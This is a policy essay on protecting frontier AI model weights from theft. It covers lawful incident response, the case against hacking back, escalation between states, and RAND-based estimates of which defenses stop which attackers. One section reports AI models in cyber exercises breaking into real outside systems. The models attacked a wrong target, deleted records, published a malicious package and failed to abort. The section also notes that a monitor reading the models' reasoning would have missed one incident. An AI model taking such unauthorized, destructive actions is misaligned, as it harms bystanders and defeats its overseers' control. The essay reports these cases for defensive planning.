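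In May 2025, Japan passed what it calls an active cyber defense law, which lets the police, and in the most serious cases the armed forces, enter servers used in attacks and neutralize them. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission. The law gives private companies no power to enter an attacker's server. It also lets the government analyze some internet traffic data and requires operators of important infrastructure to report intrusions.

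Japan and the United States have both expanded what can be done to an attacker's server, but in each country the government still decides whether to act. Japan uses its own officers to carry out the operation, while the American program can use a contractor.

### A rented server in the Netherlands

Suppose an American developer's threat hunters find one of its machines sending compressed weights to a server in the Netherlands. A Dutch hosting company owns the address and rents the server to an unknown customer. About 40 gigabytes have already gone. The thief could copy them onward in less than six minutes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, so the developer should make its first calls simultaneously.

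| Whom to call | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | Disconnect the server and preserve its contents | It may be slow to answer, or warn its customer |
| The FBI | Ask Dutch police to act, and connect the case to others | It can't seize a server in the Netherlands itself |
| Dutch police | Order the host to preserve data, or seize the server | They need enough evidence under Dutch law |
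| CISA and its Dutch counterpart | Find the right person at the host, and warn others | They don't carry out seizures |
| Lawyers in both countries | Seek court orders and the customer's identity | Orders usually take days |

Going through the FBI can be faster than it sounds. The Netherlands and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member to run a 24-hour contact point. A member preparing a formal request for data can ask another member to have the data preserved for at least 60 days. If the files have moved to another EU country, Dutch authorities can demand data from a provider there under European rules in force since August 2026. In an emergency, the provider must hand over the data within eight hours.

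In the first hour, the developer can lawfully do the following:

1. Cut the connection to the Dutch address, isolate the machine that was sending the weights and cancel the credentials the intruder used.
2. Save that machine's memory and logs before anyone restarts it. They may show which parts of the model have gone.
3. Look up the host in the public register of internet addresses and phone its security desk. Give it the server's address, the times and a short description of the theft.
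4. Ask the host to disconnect the server from the internet but leave it running, because its memory may hold the key to an encrypted disk. Ask it to copy the disk and delete nothing.
5. Phone the FBI and ask for an urgent preservation request. Send it the same facts.
6. Search the developer's own traffic for other destinations, since the thief may be using several servers.

The host can usually suspend a customer under its own terms, but it may refuse to show the developer what is on the disk. The developer shouldn't press the host to break the law, since the police can obtain the contents lawfully.

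The hardest moment may come when the hunters find the Dutch server's username and password in the intruder's upload program. They could log in within seconds, see how much of the model has arrived and delete it. But having the password does not authorize them to use it, and logging in would probably break both American and Dutch law. Deleting the files could also destroy the record of where the thief sent them next. The hunters should give the password to the FBI and let the authorities decide whether they may use it.

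If the host doesn't answer, the developer can call the host's internet provider, which may be able to block the server's address. Calling a host that works with thieves may only alert them, so the developer should ask the FBI before contacting a host with a bad reputation.

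## Offense and the risk of escalation

Logging in to the Dutch server and deleting the files would probably have been a crime. But Congress could change the law, and the August program already lets vetted companies do much the same thing for the government. So it matters whether striking back would protect the weights if it were legal.

### The case for striking back

Offense looks most attractive in the first hours after a theft. The developer may be the only one who knows where the files went, and it can recognize them faster than the police can. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, breaking into one rented server seems a small wrong by comparison.

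The argument depends on four premises: the developer can identify the thief, it can reach the stolen copy in time, destroying that copy removes the harm, and the prospect of reprisals deters other thieves.

A developer can delete a file if it knows which machine holds it, and its own logs may contain the address, but it can't punish anyone without knowing who they are. *A Blueprint for Cyber Deterrence* (Cilluffo, Cardash and Salmoiraghi, 2012) points out that states can hire criminals to attack for them, and that attackers are harder to identify when a victim is slow to report. AI attackers may make this harder still. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes a four-day operation in July 2026 in which AI agents broke into at least 85 accounts on Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security firm that reported it couldn't tell which AI model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital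 ministry confirmed an intrusion without naming a culprit.

Reaching the stolen copy in time is harder. At one gigabit a second, a thief can copy a model compressed to 125 gigabytes in about 17 minutes. The thief can also forward each piece as it arrives, so the developer may never be able to reach a machine that holds the only stolen copy.

Deleting stolen weights is most likely to work early in a theft, when it is least needed. If threat hunters notice the theft after a third of the weights have gone, they can cut the connection at the developer's end and leave the thief with a fragment of little use. Deleting the fragment would only force the thief to start again. Deletion would be far more valuable once the thief has the whole model, but by then the thief has probably had many chances to copy it.

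Destroying a copy removes the harm only if no other copy survives. If the developer had an independent 90 percent chance of finding and deleting each copy, it would delete all of them about 59 percent of the time if there were five (0.9⁵) and about 35 percent if there were ten. If one copy is on a drive in a safe, the developer has no chance of deleting them all and no way of knowing that the drive exists. Deletion could still work against a careless thief who kept no backup, but a hosting company or the police can often deal with such a thief lawfully.

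Deterrence works only if the thief expects to lose more than they gain:

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > value of the stolen model

Suppose a state thinks a model is worth $1 billion and sees a 10 percent chance that anyone will prove its guilt and respond. It will steal the model unless the response would cost it more than $10 billion. A government might impose that cost through sanctions, but a company that deletes some files would impose far less. Cilluffo and colleagues favor deterrence but warn against treating it as a substitute for resilience, the ability to recover from an attack, which they think may deter attackers by itself. A developer can't recover from weight theft in the same way, so the nearest equivalent is to make the theft likely to fail.

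### Google's look inside a server in Taiwan

In December 2009, Google's engineers began to suspect that Chinese intruders were breaking into private Gmail accounts, in a campaign now known as Aurora. According to NDTV's *The unproved charge in Google's China stance* (2010), the company began a secret counteroffensive and got into a computer in Taiwan that it suspected was the source. The engineers saw evidence there of attacks on at least 33 other companies, including Adobe and Northrop Grumman. Google alerted American intelligence and law enforcement officials and worked with them to trace the attackers to mainland China.

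This is probably the best precedent for entering an attacker's server, because what Google learned there could help other victims. But NDTV does not mention Google recovering or destroying any stolen data, so the precedent supports gathering information rather than deleting files.

Even from inside the server, the engineers couldn't prove that the Chinese government was responsible. They also couldn't tell whether the intruders wanted commercial secrets, dissidents' email or a way to plant spyware. This uncertainty held back the Obama administration's response.

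Later reporting suggested another motive. Datamation's *China's Aurora Attack Was Really a Counterespionage Effort* relays a *Washington Post* report that the intruders had reached a database with years of information about US surveillance targets, apparently to find out which Chinese agents the Americans were watching. A former official quoted in Dark Reading's *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* cautioned that the intruders might instead have meant to mislead American agencies. A company choosing a reprisal in January 2010 would have done so without understanding the attack's purpose.

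### How a spammer closed Blue Security

Blue Security, a small Israeli company, fought junk email with a program called Blue Frog, which had roughly half a million users. For each spam message a user received, the program could send a request to stop to the website the message advertised. When hundreds of thousands of users did this together, their requests flooded the site. Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official who advised the company, considered this legal. Anne Mitchell, who ran an institute on spam policy, thought it broke computer crime laws.

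It worked for a time. Singel (2006) reports in *Under Attack, Spam Fighter Folds* that six of the world's ten largest spam operations agreed to use the company's tool to remove its members from their mailing lists.

A spammer known as PharmaMaster retaliated. Starting on May 2, 2006, he used a large network of hijacked computers to overwhelm Blue Security's servers, and he made its homepage unreachable from outside Israel. He also sent large amounts of spam to the service's members. The removal tool had probably helped him identify them, because any address it removed from a list had to belong to a member.

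When Blue Security posted a message on its old blog, the spammer attacked the company that hosted it and took thousands of other blogs offline. The attacks also hit hundreds of thousands of websites and mail servers at Tucows, a Canadian internet company. The Register's *Blue Security calls it quits after attack by renegade spammer* (2006) adds that the attacks disrupted five large hosting providers in the United States and Canada. Blue Security shut the service down after about two weeks. Its chief executive, Eran Reshef, said carrying on would have meant an all-out online war, which the company didn't "have the authority to start."

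Persuading most of the spammers didn't protect the company, because one determined opponent was enough to close it. An AI developer has far more money and stronger networks, so it would withstand a similar flood better. But it also has many more customers who would suffer, and a state that had stolen its weights could do much worse than a spammer. Swire was more hopeful, and thought the approach could succeed if large internet providers or the government adopted it.

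### The seizure of August 2026

On August 26, 2026, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two tools, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched networks for weaknesses, and QTRouter relayed the attackers' traffic. According to Kang Lee, a contractor group built the tools while working for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The group's targets included NASA and the US Senate.

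QScan's scanning machines reported to central domains, so seizing those domains should have cut the operators off from the machines. The seizure also avoided the risk of damaging a stranger's computer. But the group had been active from May 2018 until June 2026, and had broken into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in 2024. The seizure could not recover any data the group had copied there.

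A government that wants to protect weights can achieve more by disrupting a hacking group's tools before a theft than by looking for the stolen files afterward. The group's scanning network has to stay online to be useful, which gives the government something to seize, but stolen weights can be used offline.

### Automatic counterattacks

If a thief can copy the weights elsewhere within minutes, a counterattack that needs approval from lawyers and managers will usually come too late. A developer might therefore want to let an AI agent find the server and delete the files. Tests of Anthropic's models in 2026 offer some evidence of how that could go wrong.

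Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The task was to find a secret on a fictional target's machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake.

| Model | What happened | Danger in a counterattack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Hitting the wrong target |
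| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Harming bystanders |
| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real | Stopping too late |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Having no reliable way to stop |

Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted targets would therefore help, but only if it is correct. A thief could leave false evidence that leads the agent to a hospital's server.

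Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. In a test that recreated part of the situation, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30 percent of the time. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from various points.

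The models ran without their normal safeguards against hacking, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But a developer that wanted an automatic counterattack would give that instruction, and would probably have to relax the same safeguards.

Monitoring could catch some mistakes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this behavior. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have wrongly classified the situation as not real based on that reasoning. Automation is much safer inside the developer's own network, where a colleague may lose 15 minutes of work to a mistaken block, than outside it, where a mistake could delete a stranger's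 files and nobody could reliably undo the deletion.

### How a counterattack could spread

The risk of misattribution accumulates over repeated counterattacks. A company that is 90 percent sure of its target each time has about a 65 percent chance of hitting at least one wrong target in ten counterattacks, assuming its errors are independent. An intruder who wants to provoke a conflict can also make misattribution more likely by using another group's tools and servers.

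Even a correct trace may lead to an innocent owner. Attackers relay their traffic through other people's machines, as QTRouter's users did. Suppose the last address in the trace belongs to a clinic in South Korea, and the American developer disables that server. The clinic may lose its patient records, the thief can switch to another relay, and the South Korean government would have reason to investigate the developer. Copying the server's contents without changing anything would do less damage, but it would still expose the clinic's data.

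If the thief works for a state, that state can retaliate in ways a company can't match. It could attack the developer's data centers, arrest employees who travel there, or harass its customers. The developer can't threaten military action in return, and its own government may not want to risk a crisis over an operation it never approved.

A foreign government may also treat the company's attack as an American one. Hezbollah's leader reasoned similarly when he said that America would bear responsibility if Israel attacked Iran, as Cilluffo and colleagues recount. An AI company's independence may be just as hard to believe as Israel's. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies. The August program then let companies hack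 on the government's behalf. A foreign officer who finds an AI developer in a military network has little reason to assume that it acted alone, and may have only minutes to judge whether the intrusion begins a larger attack.

### Leaving offense to the state

A government is better placed to handle these dangers. It can compare the developer's evidence with intercepted messages, check that no ally is already watching the same server, and explain itself to the other state through diplomats. It can also decide that the risk isn't worth taking. But these abilities don't help it find a copy of the weights on a drive that is kept offline.

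US Cyber Command defends the American military's computer systems, supports commanders in a conflict and can enter foreign networks to disrupt attackers. In 2018, Congress authorized proportionate action of this last kind against active, continuing campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. It is unclear whether the theft of one model would count as such a campaign. A developer can ask for help but can't order an operation, and if the server is in the United States, the FBI handles the case. The government may also prefer to leave a thief's server running so that it can gather intelligence from the files.

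A state could attack the computers that run the stolen model instead of the file, an option that hardly makes sense for a company. Serving a frontier model to millions of people takes large data centers, which satellites can see. But a small group that wants help with one weapon needs far fewer machines. Attacking a data center is also much more likely to start a conflict than deleting a file.

President Trump announced another possible defender, the AI Force, on September 19, 2026. He compared it to the Space Force and said it would look out for what is "bad" in AI. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) notes that its tasks were unclear and that a new branch of the armed forces would need an act of Congress. In *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, Graham (2026) likewise found few details about its mission, authority or place in the government.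 Klippenstein's *Trump Announces New “AI Force”* (2026) quotes Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, who called the comparison with the Space Force "the shape of an answer, but without the substance." Others imagined an expert body, a White House office or a military takeover of the industry. The announcement gave the AI Force no stated mandate to pursue weight thieves, so a developer shouldn't rely on it.

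### Will states sabotage each other's AI projects?

A developer may also face a state that wants to stop its work rather than copy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power will wait while a rival builds AI that would let the rival dominate other states if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They expect states to disable such projects before completion, and this threat should discourage anyone from starting one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

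Their example of an escalation ladder runs as follows:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, which includes stealing weights and quietly degrading a training run.
3. Overt sabotage, such as deleting code or attacking a data center's power supply through the network.
4. Physical attacks on data centers or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities.

Stealing weights is on the second rung and deleting code is on the third, so a developer that broke into a state's servers to delete weights the state had stolen might be answering a covert act with an overt one. The state could then see the developer as the side that escalated.

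Critics doubt that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two with a formula for how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the loss from the attempt itself. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile once victory is worth about 122. At a 10 percent chance, victory must be worth 9,100. Missiles that can survive a first strike lower π, which makes waiting safe. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting isn't safe, because the loser can't retaliate against a rival with vastly superior AI, and a rival that loses control of its AI ruins both.

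This objection is less damaging to MAIM than it appears, since Hendrycks and colleagues want states to act before the winner finishes. But it explains why states might act early and on thin evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a state that believes its sovereignty is threatened might even risk nuclear war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability would also require both sides to have enough visibility into each other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if well-funded projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles, which it considers dangerously unstable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), argue that mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work.

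Hendrycks and colleagues want weights protected from terrorists and other rogue actors, but they advise against fortifying data centers so heavily that rival states can't disable them. These aims conflict, because an isolated network hinders both thieves and saboteurs. A developer can't sensibly leave a gap for a cautious rival state, because a criminal group could use it too. Inspections are a better way to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could one day carry them out on-site and report only whether a project keeps to agreed limits. Governments would be responsible for arranging these inspections.

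Threat hunters can also look for signs of sabotage, such as unexplained changes to training data, code and checkpoints, or chips that fail unusually often. Egress limits don't help against an intruder who changes the weights or the training data instead of copying them. A slightly disappointing model may not arouse suspicion, because training results vary even without interference.

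## Which attackers each stage can stop

A developer that leaves offense to the state still has to divide its money among the other four stages, and the best split depends on which attackers each stage can stop. RAND has produced the most systematic estimates of what attackers can do.

### What each class of attacker can do

RAND scored its 38 routes of attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on the chance that a single operation succeeds. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) have a more than 60 percent chance of success on 13 routes, compared with 18 for the standard operations of capable states (OC4) and 29 for those states' top-priority operations (OC5).

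The table gives the average score in each of RAND's nine categories.

| Category of attack | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or guessed credentials | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Running unauthorized code | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Supply chain | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Going around the main security system | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribes and planted staff | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
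| Physical access | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Breaking the access controls themselves | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Isolated networks, wiretaps and stray signals | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

These averages are crude, since an attacker picks the best route in a category rather than a typical one. But by this measure, an OC4 team is already surprisingly close to the top score at ordinary hacking. A top-priority OC5 operation mostly adds spies, burglars and ways into networks that have no internet connection.

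The scores describe attacks on an average technology company at SL1, so a frontier developer should do better. An attack counts as a success if it helps the thief toward the weights, even if the thief needs several more attacks to get them. RAND calls the scores a rough average of expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about hacking and the weaker classes of attacker, but much less about physical attacks, human intelligence and states. Several experts with national security backgrounds told RAND that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, which suggests the scores for states may be too low.

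### The five stages graded

Each grade below rates how well a defense would stop a single well-run operation to steal a usable copy of the weights. An A means the defense would stop nearly all such operations, a B most, a C some, and a D few or none. A grade marked "E" has support from real intrusions, and one marked "J" rests on judgment. The grades assume that the developer implements the defense well on an ordinary company network, except in the last row, where the weights are on an isolated network.

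| Stage | Alone or combined | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Alone | C (J) | D (E) | D (E) |
| Passive defense | Alone | D (J) | D (J) | D (J) |
| | With architecture | C (E) | D (E) | D (J) |
| Active defense | Alone | C (J) | D (J) | D (J) |
| | With the two stages before it | B (J) | C (E) | D (J) |
| Intelligence | Alone | D (J) | D (J) | D (J) |
| | With the three stages before it | B (J) | C (J) | D (J) |
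| Offense | Alone | D (J) | D (J) | D (J) |
| | With the four stages before it | B (J) | C (J) | D (J) |
| First four stages, weights isolated | Combined | A (J) | B (J) | C (J) |

Active defense alone gets a C against OC3 because criminals in a hurry are conspicuous enough for analysts to spot them even on a badly organized network. Intelligence stops attackers only when someone acts on it. It helps hunters work faster, but probably not enough to raise the grade by a full letter. Offense adds nothing to the combined grade because a thief can copy the files before anyone reaches the server.

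Only five of the 30 grades rest on evidence, and those come from a handful of cases. The OC5 column is the weakest. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, judges that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against OC5 operations. Nevo wants American intelligence agencies and Cyber Command to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Such exercises could replace many of the J grades with ones based on evidence.

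### Four past intrusions

In 2020, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network management program from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organizations installed an infected update, and the intruders broke further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Architecture failed first, because the intruders had got into the system SolarWinds used to build its software. Passive defenses at the customers then failed because the updates carried SolarWinds' genuine signature. They did work in some places, though. CISA later said that some networks whose firewalls blocked the Orion server's outgoing connections had suffered no further intrusion.

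Active defense caught the intruders about nine months after the first infected updates went out. Security staff at FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, saw that a second phone had been registered for logging in to an employee's account. They called the employee, who knew nothing about it. By then the intruders had already taken some of FireEye's own hacking tools. Microsoft's president estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation, which would put it in OC5. But as a victim, Microsoft had some reason to make the attackers sound formidable, so OC4 may be closer.

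**Storm-0558, 2023.** The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a Chinese espionage group read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to make its own login tokens. This relied on two failures of architecture. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off, and a separate flaw let a key for consumer accounts open government accounts too. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but, nine months after the intrusion was discovered, still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

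The State Department caught the group with an alert its staff had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi." The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The group had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks. At the earlier example's rate of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would have taken 125 gigabytes of weights in about 13 days. To make that theft last six weeks, the developer would have had to limit the thief to about 3 gigabytes a day.

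**Linwei Ding, 2022–2023.** Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. According to his 2024 indictment, he spent about a year pasting material into a notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. Architecture failed because he could read and copy so much, and passive defense failed because the uploads didn't stand out. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, but Ding explained it away. The company searched his past activity and found the rest only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. Hunting worked, but it started more than a year late and depended on information from outside the company.

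A jury convicted Ding on 14 counts in January 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld those for stealing trade secrets. Ding is appealing. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." It still went unnoticed for a year, which is a poor sign for defenses against insiders. However, Ding took documents, which are far smaller than weights. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human intelligence the most serious threat to research secrets of this kind.

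**Stuxnet**, a program discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, but the program crossed the air gap on removable drives, probably with the help of contractors. It used four zero-days and stolen signing keys, and it showed the operators recordings of normal readings while the centrifuges broke. Architecture and passive defense both failed, and there is no public sign that hunters at the plant found anything. A small security firm in Belarus discovered the program while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting.

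Stuxnet is the best evidence that an OC5 operation can cross an air gap, but it involved moving only about half a megabyte into a network, whereas stealing weights means moving at least 100 gigabytes out. That much data is hard to send by hidden radio signal but fits easily on a memory card, so an isolated network protects weights only if guards also control what people carry out of the building.

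### Why hunting and decoys help most against OC4

An OC3 gang often fails at the earlier stages, or reveals itself by demanding a ransom. An OC4 team usually gets in, but then it has to find the weights on a network it doesn't know, collect credentials, move from machine to machine and spend days copying. Being able to try many times helps attackers get in, but once they are inside, each step gives the defender another chance to notice them. If the theft takes 20 steps and hunters have a 5 percent chance of noticing each one, they will notice at least one about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

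An OC4 team also reuses its methods, because its sponsors run many operations and can't invent new methods for each. In the 2026 campaign that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds hack, the intruders registered their own devices with victims' accounts, much as they had when FireEye caught them. The team's other weakness is that it has to explore the network it breaks into, and decoys exploit this.

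An OC5 operation can avoid most of these steps. An engineer recruited by a foreign service already knows where the weights are and has a reason to use them, so the engineer doesn't need to explore the network or risk touching a decoy. If the theft takes two steps instead of 20, the hunters' chance of detecting it falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent. A chip or network card tampered with at the factory can copy data without the operating system logging it. A technician can remove a drive or leave behind a small device such as the $180 USB cable that RAND mentions, which gives its owner full remote control of a computer.

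OC4 teams can do some of this too. RAND scores them 5 on two of its three supply chain routes, and 4 on both bribery and extortion. But a top-priority operation can combine the routes and spend years preparing. For planting a job candidate, RAND gives OC3 a 1, OC4 a 3 and OC5 a 5. The defenses that work against a planted employee are vetting and, mostly, architectural measures such as two-person approval and limiting how many people have access. Hunters still have some chance because even the best teams make mistakes, but a developer can't rely on those mistakes.

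### How AI moves attackers up the scale

RAND defined its classes partly by labor. An OC3 operation has up to about ten experienced professionals working for several months, and an OC4 operation has up to a hundred people for a year. AI agents now do much of that work. Some of the cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 would have looked like the work of a larger class two years earlier:

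| Who | What they did with AI |
|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month |
| A Russian-speaking criminal operation | Attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days |
| An affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Took login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours |

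The attack on the 30 companies is the closest to weight theft. The attackers tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. That is modest evidence that ordinary defenses still hold against AI-assisted criminals. The attackers couldn't even run the model through someone else's account, which is easier than stealing its weights.

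The students' group is more worrying for threat hunters because it also found previously unknown flaws in a major product that companies install to detect intruders. A developer that relies on one such product could stop seeing what happens on its network without realizing it, so its hunters need a second source of evidence, such as network logs.

Anthropic's cases show small groups gaining on states in two of RAND's categories, running unauthorized code and using stolen credentials. They don't show anyone using AI to tamper with chips in a factory, tap a cable or recruit an engineer, so for weight theft Anthropic goes too far in concluding that intent, rather than sophistication, now separates states from other attackers. A criminal group with good AI is perhaps OC4 at hacking and still OC3 at everything else, but RAND's scale has only one rating per attacker. Anthropic also picked its most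 notable cases, and none depended on an entirely new technique. But apart from one case of distillation, the attackers used Anthropic's weaker models, so stronger ones may already allow more.

AI also increases the number of attempts, and even a defense that stops 95 percent of them will almost certainly fail at least once in 100 attempts.

### What AI gives defenders

Defenders can run the same search for flaws on their own software, and they start with an advantage. The students' group had to reconstruct programs from their machine code, while a developer can give its AI the original source code of everything it wrote itself. The search has to be very thorough to be enough, though. Suppose an attacker finds 12 flaws at random in a system where the developer has already found and fixed some share of them:

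| Share of flaws already fixed | Chance that all 12 are useless to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

Fixing 99 percent of the flaws in a whole company network is hopeless, but it may be possible in the few small programs that can read the weights. Good architecture makes AI more useful to the defender because it leaves less code to search.

Earlier tests showed that AI can also help analysts with alerts and decoys. Nevo worries that defenders adopt new tools more slowly than attackers. An attacker can use a tool the day it comes out, while a company has to evaluate it, approve it and fit it into critical systems. In survey figures Nevo cites, the share of companies with AI-based security management rose from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024. AI developers should be able to move faster than most companies because they have their own strongest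 models before anyone outside does, and can use the weeks before a release to look for vulnerabilities in their own networks.

### Prevention first, or detection first?

People who would spend the next dollar on prevention can cite Lee's ordering, RAND's advice to get one level working before paying for the next, and the Storm-0558 intrusion. The Cyber Safety Review Board called that intrusion preventable and found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The case for prevention is stronger still for weights because nobody can undo the theft, and an alarm that goes off after the last piece has left is too late to stop it.

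The other side assumes that someone is already inside. RAND itself, in its SL3 benchmark, tells developers to assume that attackers have access or abilities nobody expected. Against an average company, an OC4 operation has a better than 80 percent chance of succeeding on each of nine routes out of the 38. If a developer cut the chance on each of those nine to 20 percent, and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one still worked would be 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 percent. To lower that to 20 percent, the developer would have to cut the chance on each route to about 2.4 percent. Microsoft never found out how its key was stolen, so it is hard to say which preventive measure would have kept it safe.

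RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong on the list than about which ones matter most. Some thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful and cost little, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. They also split over whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. They agreed overwhelmingly on two architectural points, the importance of modern, well-built foundations and the promise of confidential computing.

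Given that agreement, a developer that still has weights on laptops should spend on prevention, partly because hunters can't do much on such a network. The answer is less obvious for a developer closer to SL3, because the cheap preventive measures are already in place and the remaining ones are slow and expensive.

### A developer near SL3 chooses

Suppose a developer near SL3 has a new model that it uses only for its own research, so it could isolate every copy. It expects one OC4 attempt to steal the weights over the network at some random time in the next three years. It can start with decoys, a hunting team or isolation. Except for the figure for isolation, the numbers here are invented, though not unreasonable:

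- Today an intruder has a 60 percent chance of reaching the weights. Copying them out then takes 12.5 days, with a 1 percent chance of detection each day.
- Decoys take a month to set up and catch a quarter of intruders before they reach the weights.
- A hunting team takes six months to hire and train, and raises the daily chance of detection to 5 percent.
- Isolation takes two years and lowers the chance of reaching the weights to 30 percent. This is the middle of RAND's range for an OC4 operation against an air-gapped network.

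The chance of a successful theft is then:

chance of reaching the weights × (1 − daily chance of detection)^12.5

| Project | Chance of theft once it is working | Average over the three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 53% |
| Decoys | 40% | 40% |
| Hunting team | 32% | 35% |
| Isolation | 26% | 44% |
| Decoys and hunting team | 24% | 27% |
| All three | 12% | 23% |

Isolation is the best single defense once it works, but it does nothing for the first two years, which makes it the worst choice over a three-year period. On these numbers, it would take about eight years to overtake the hunting team, and the model would be obsolete by then. The developer should set up decoys this month, since they cost little, and start hiring for the hunting team.

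The result depends heavily on how good the hunters are. If they raise daily detection only to 2 percent, the three-year figure for the hunting team is 48 percent, which is worse than isolation or decoys. The developer can measure the hunters' skill by having a trusted team smuggle out a file of random numbers the size of the compressed weights and counting the days until someone notices. Hunters with a 5 percent daily chance of detection will typically need about two weeks, and hunters with a 2 percent chance about five weeks. RAND's tests for SL4 include deliberate attempts to steal the weights.

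Lowering the egress limit may be cheaper than any of the three projects. If the developer halves it, the theft takes 25 days. Without hunters, the chance of theft then falls from 53 to 47 percent. With hunters, it falls from 32 to 17 percent, because each extra day is more likely to expose the attacker when someone is looking. So a dollar spent on prevention reduces the risk more when the developer has already invested in detection, and vice versa.

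An OC5 operation could use a recruited engineer or a tampered chip to get past the decoys and most of the hunting, so those two projects would barely change the outcome. Isolation would help somewhat, but RAND gives an OC5 operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting into even an air-gapped network. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities built for SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes starting with small pilot sites that only run finished models. A developer that expects to become a top-priority target should begin planning the isolated network now, while it hires the hunters, because isolation is the only one of the three projects that does much against such an attacker, and it takes the longest to build.
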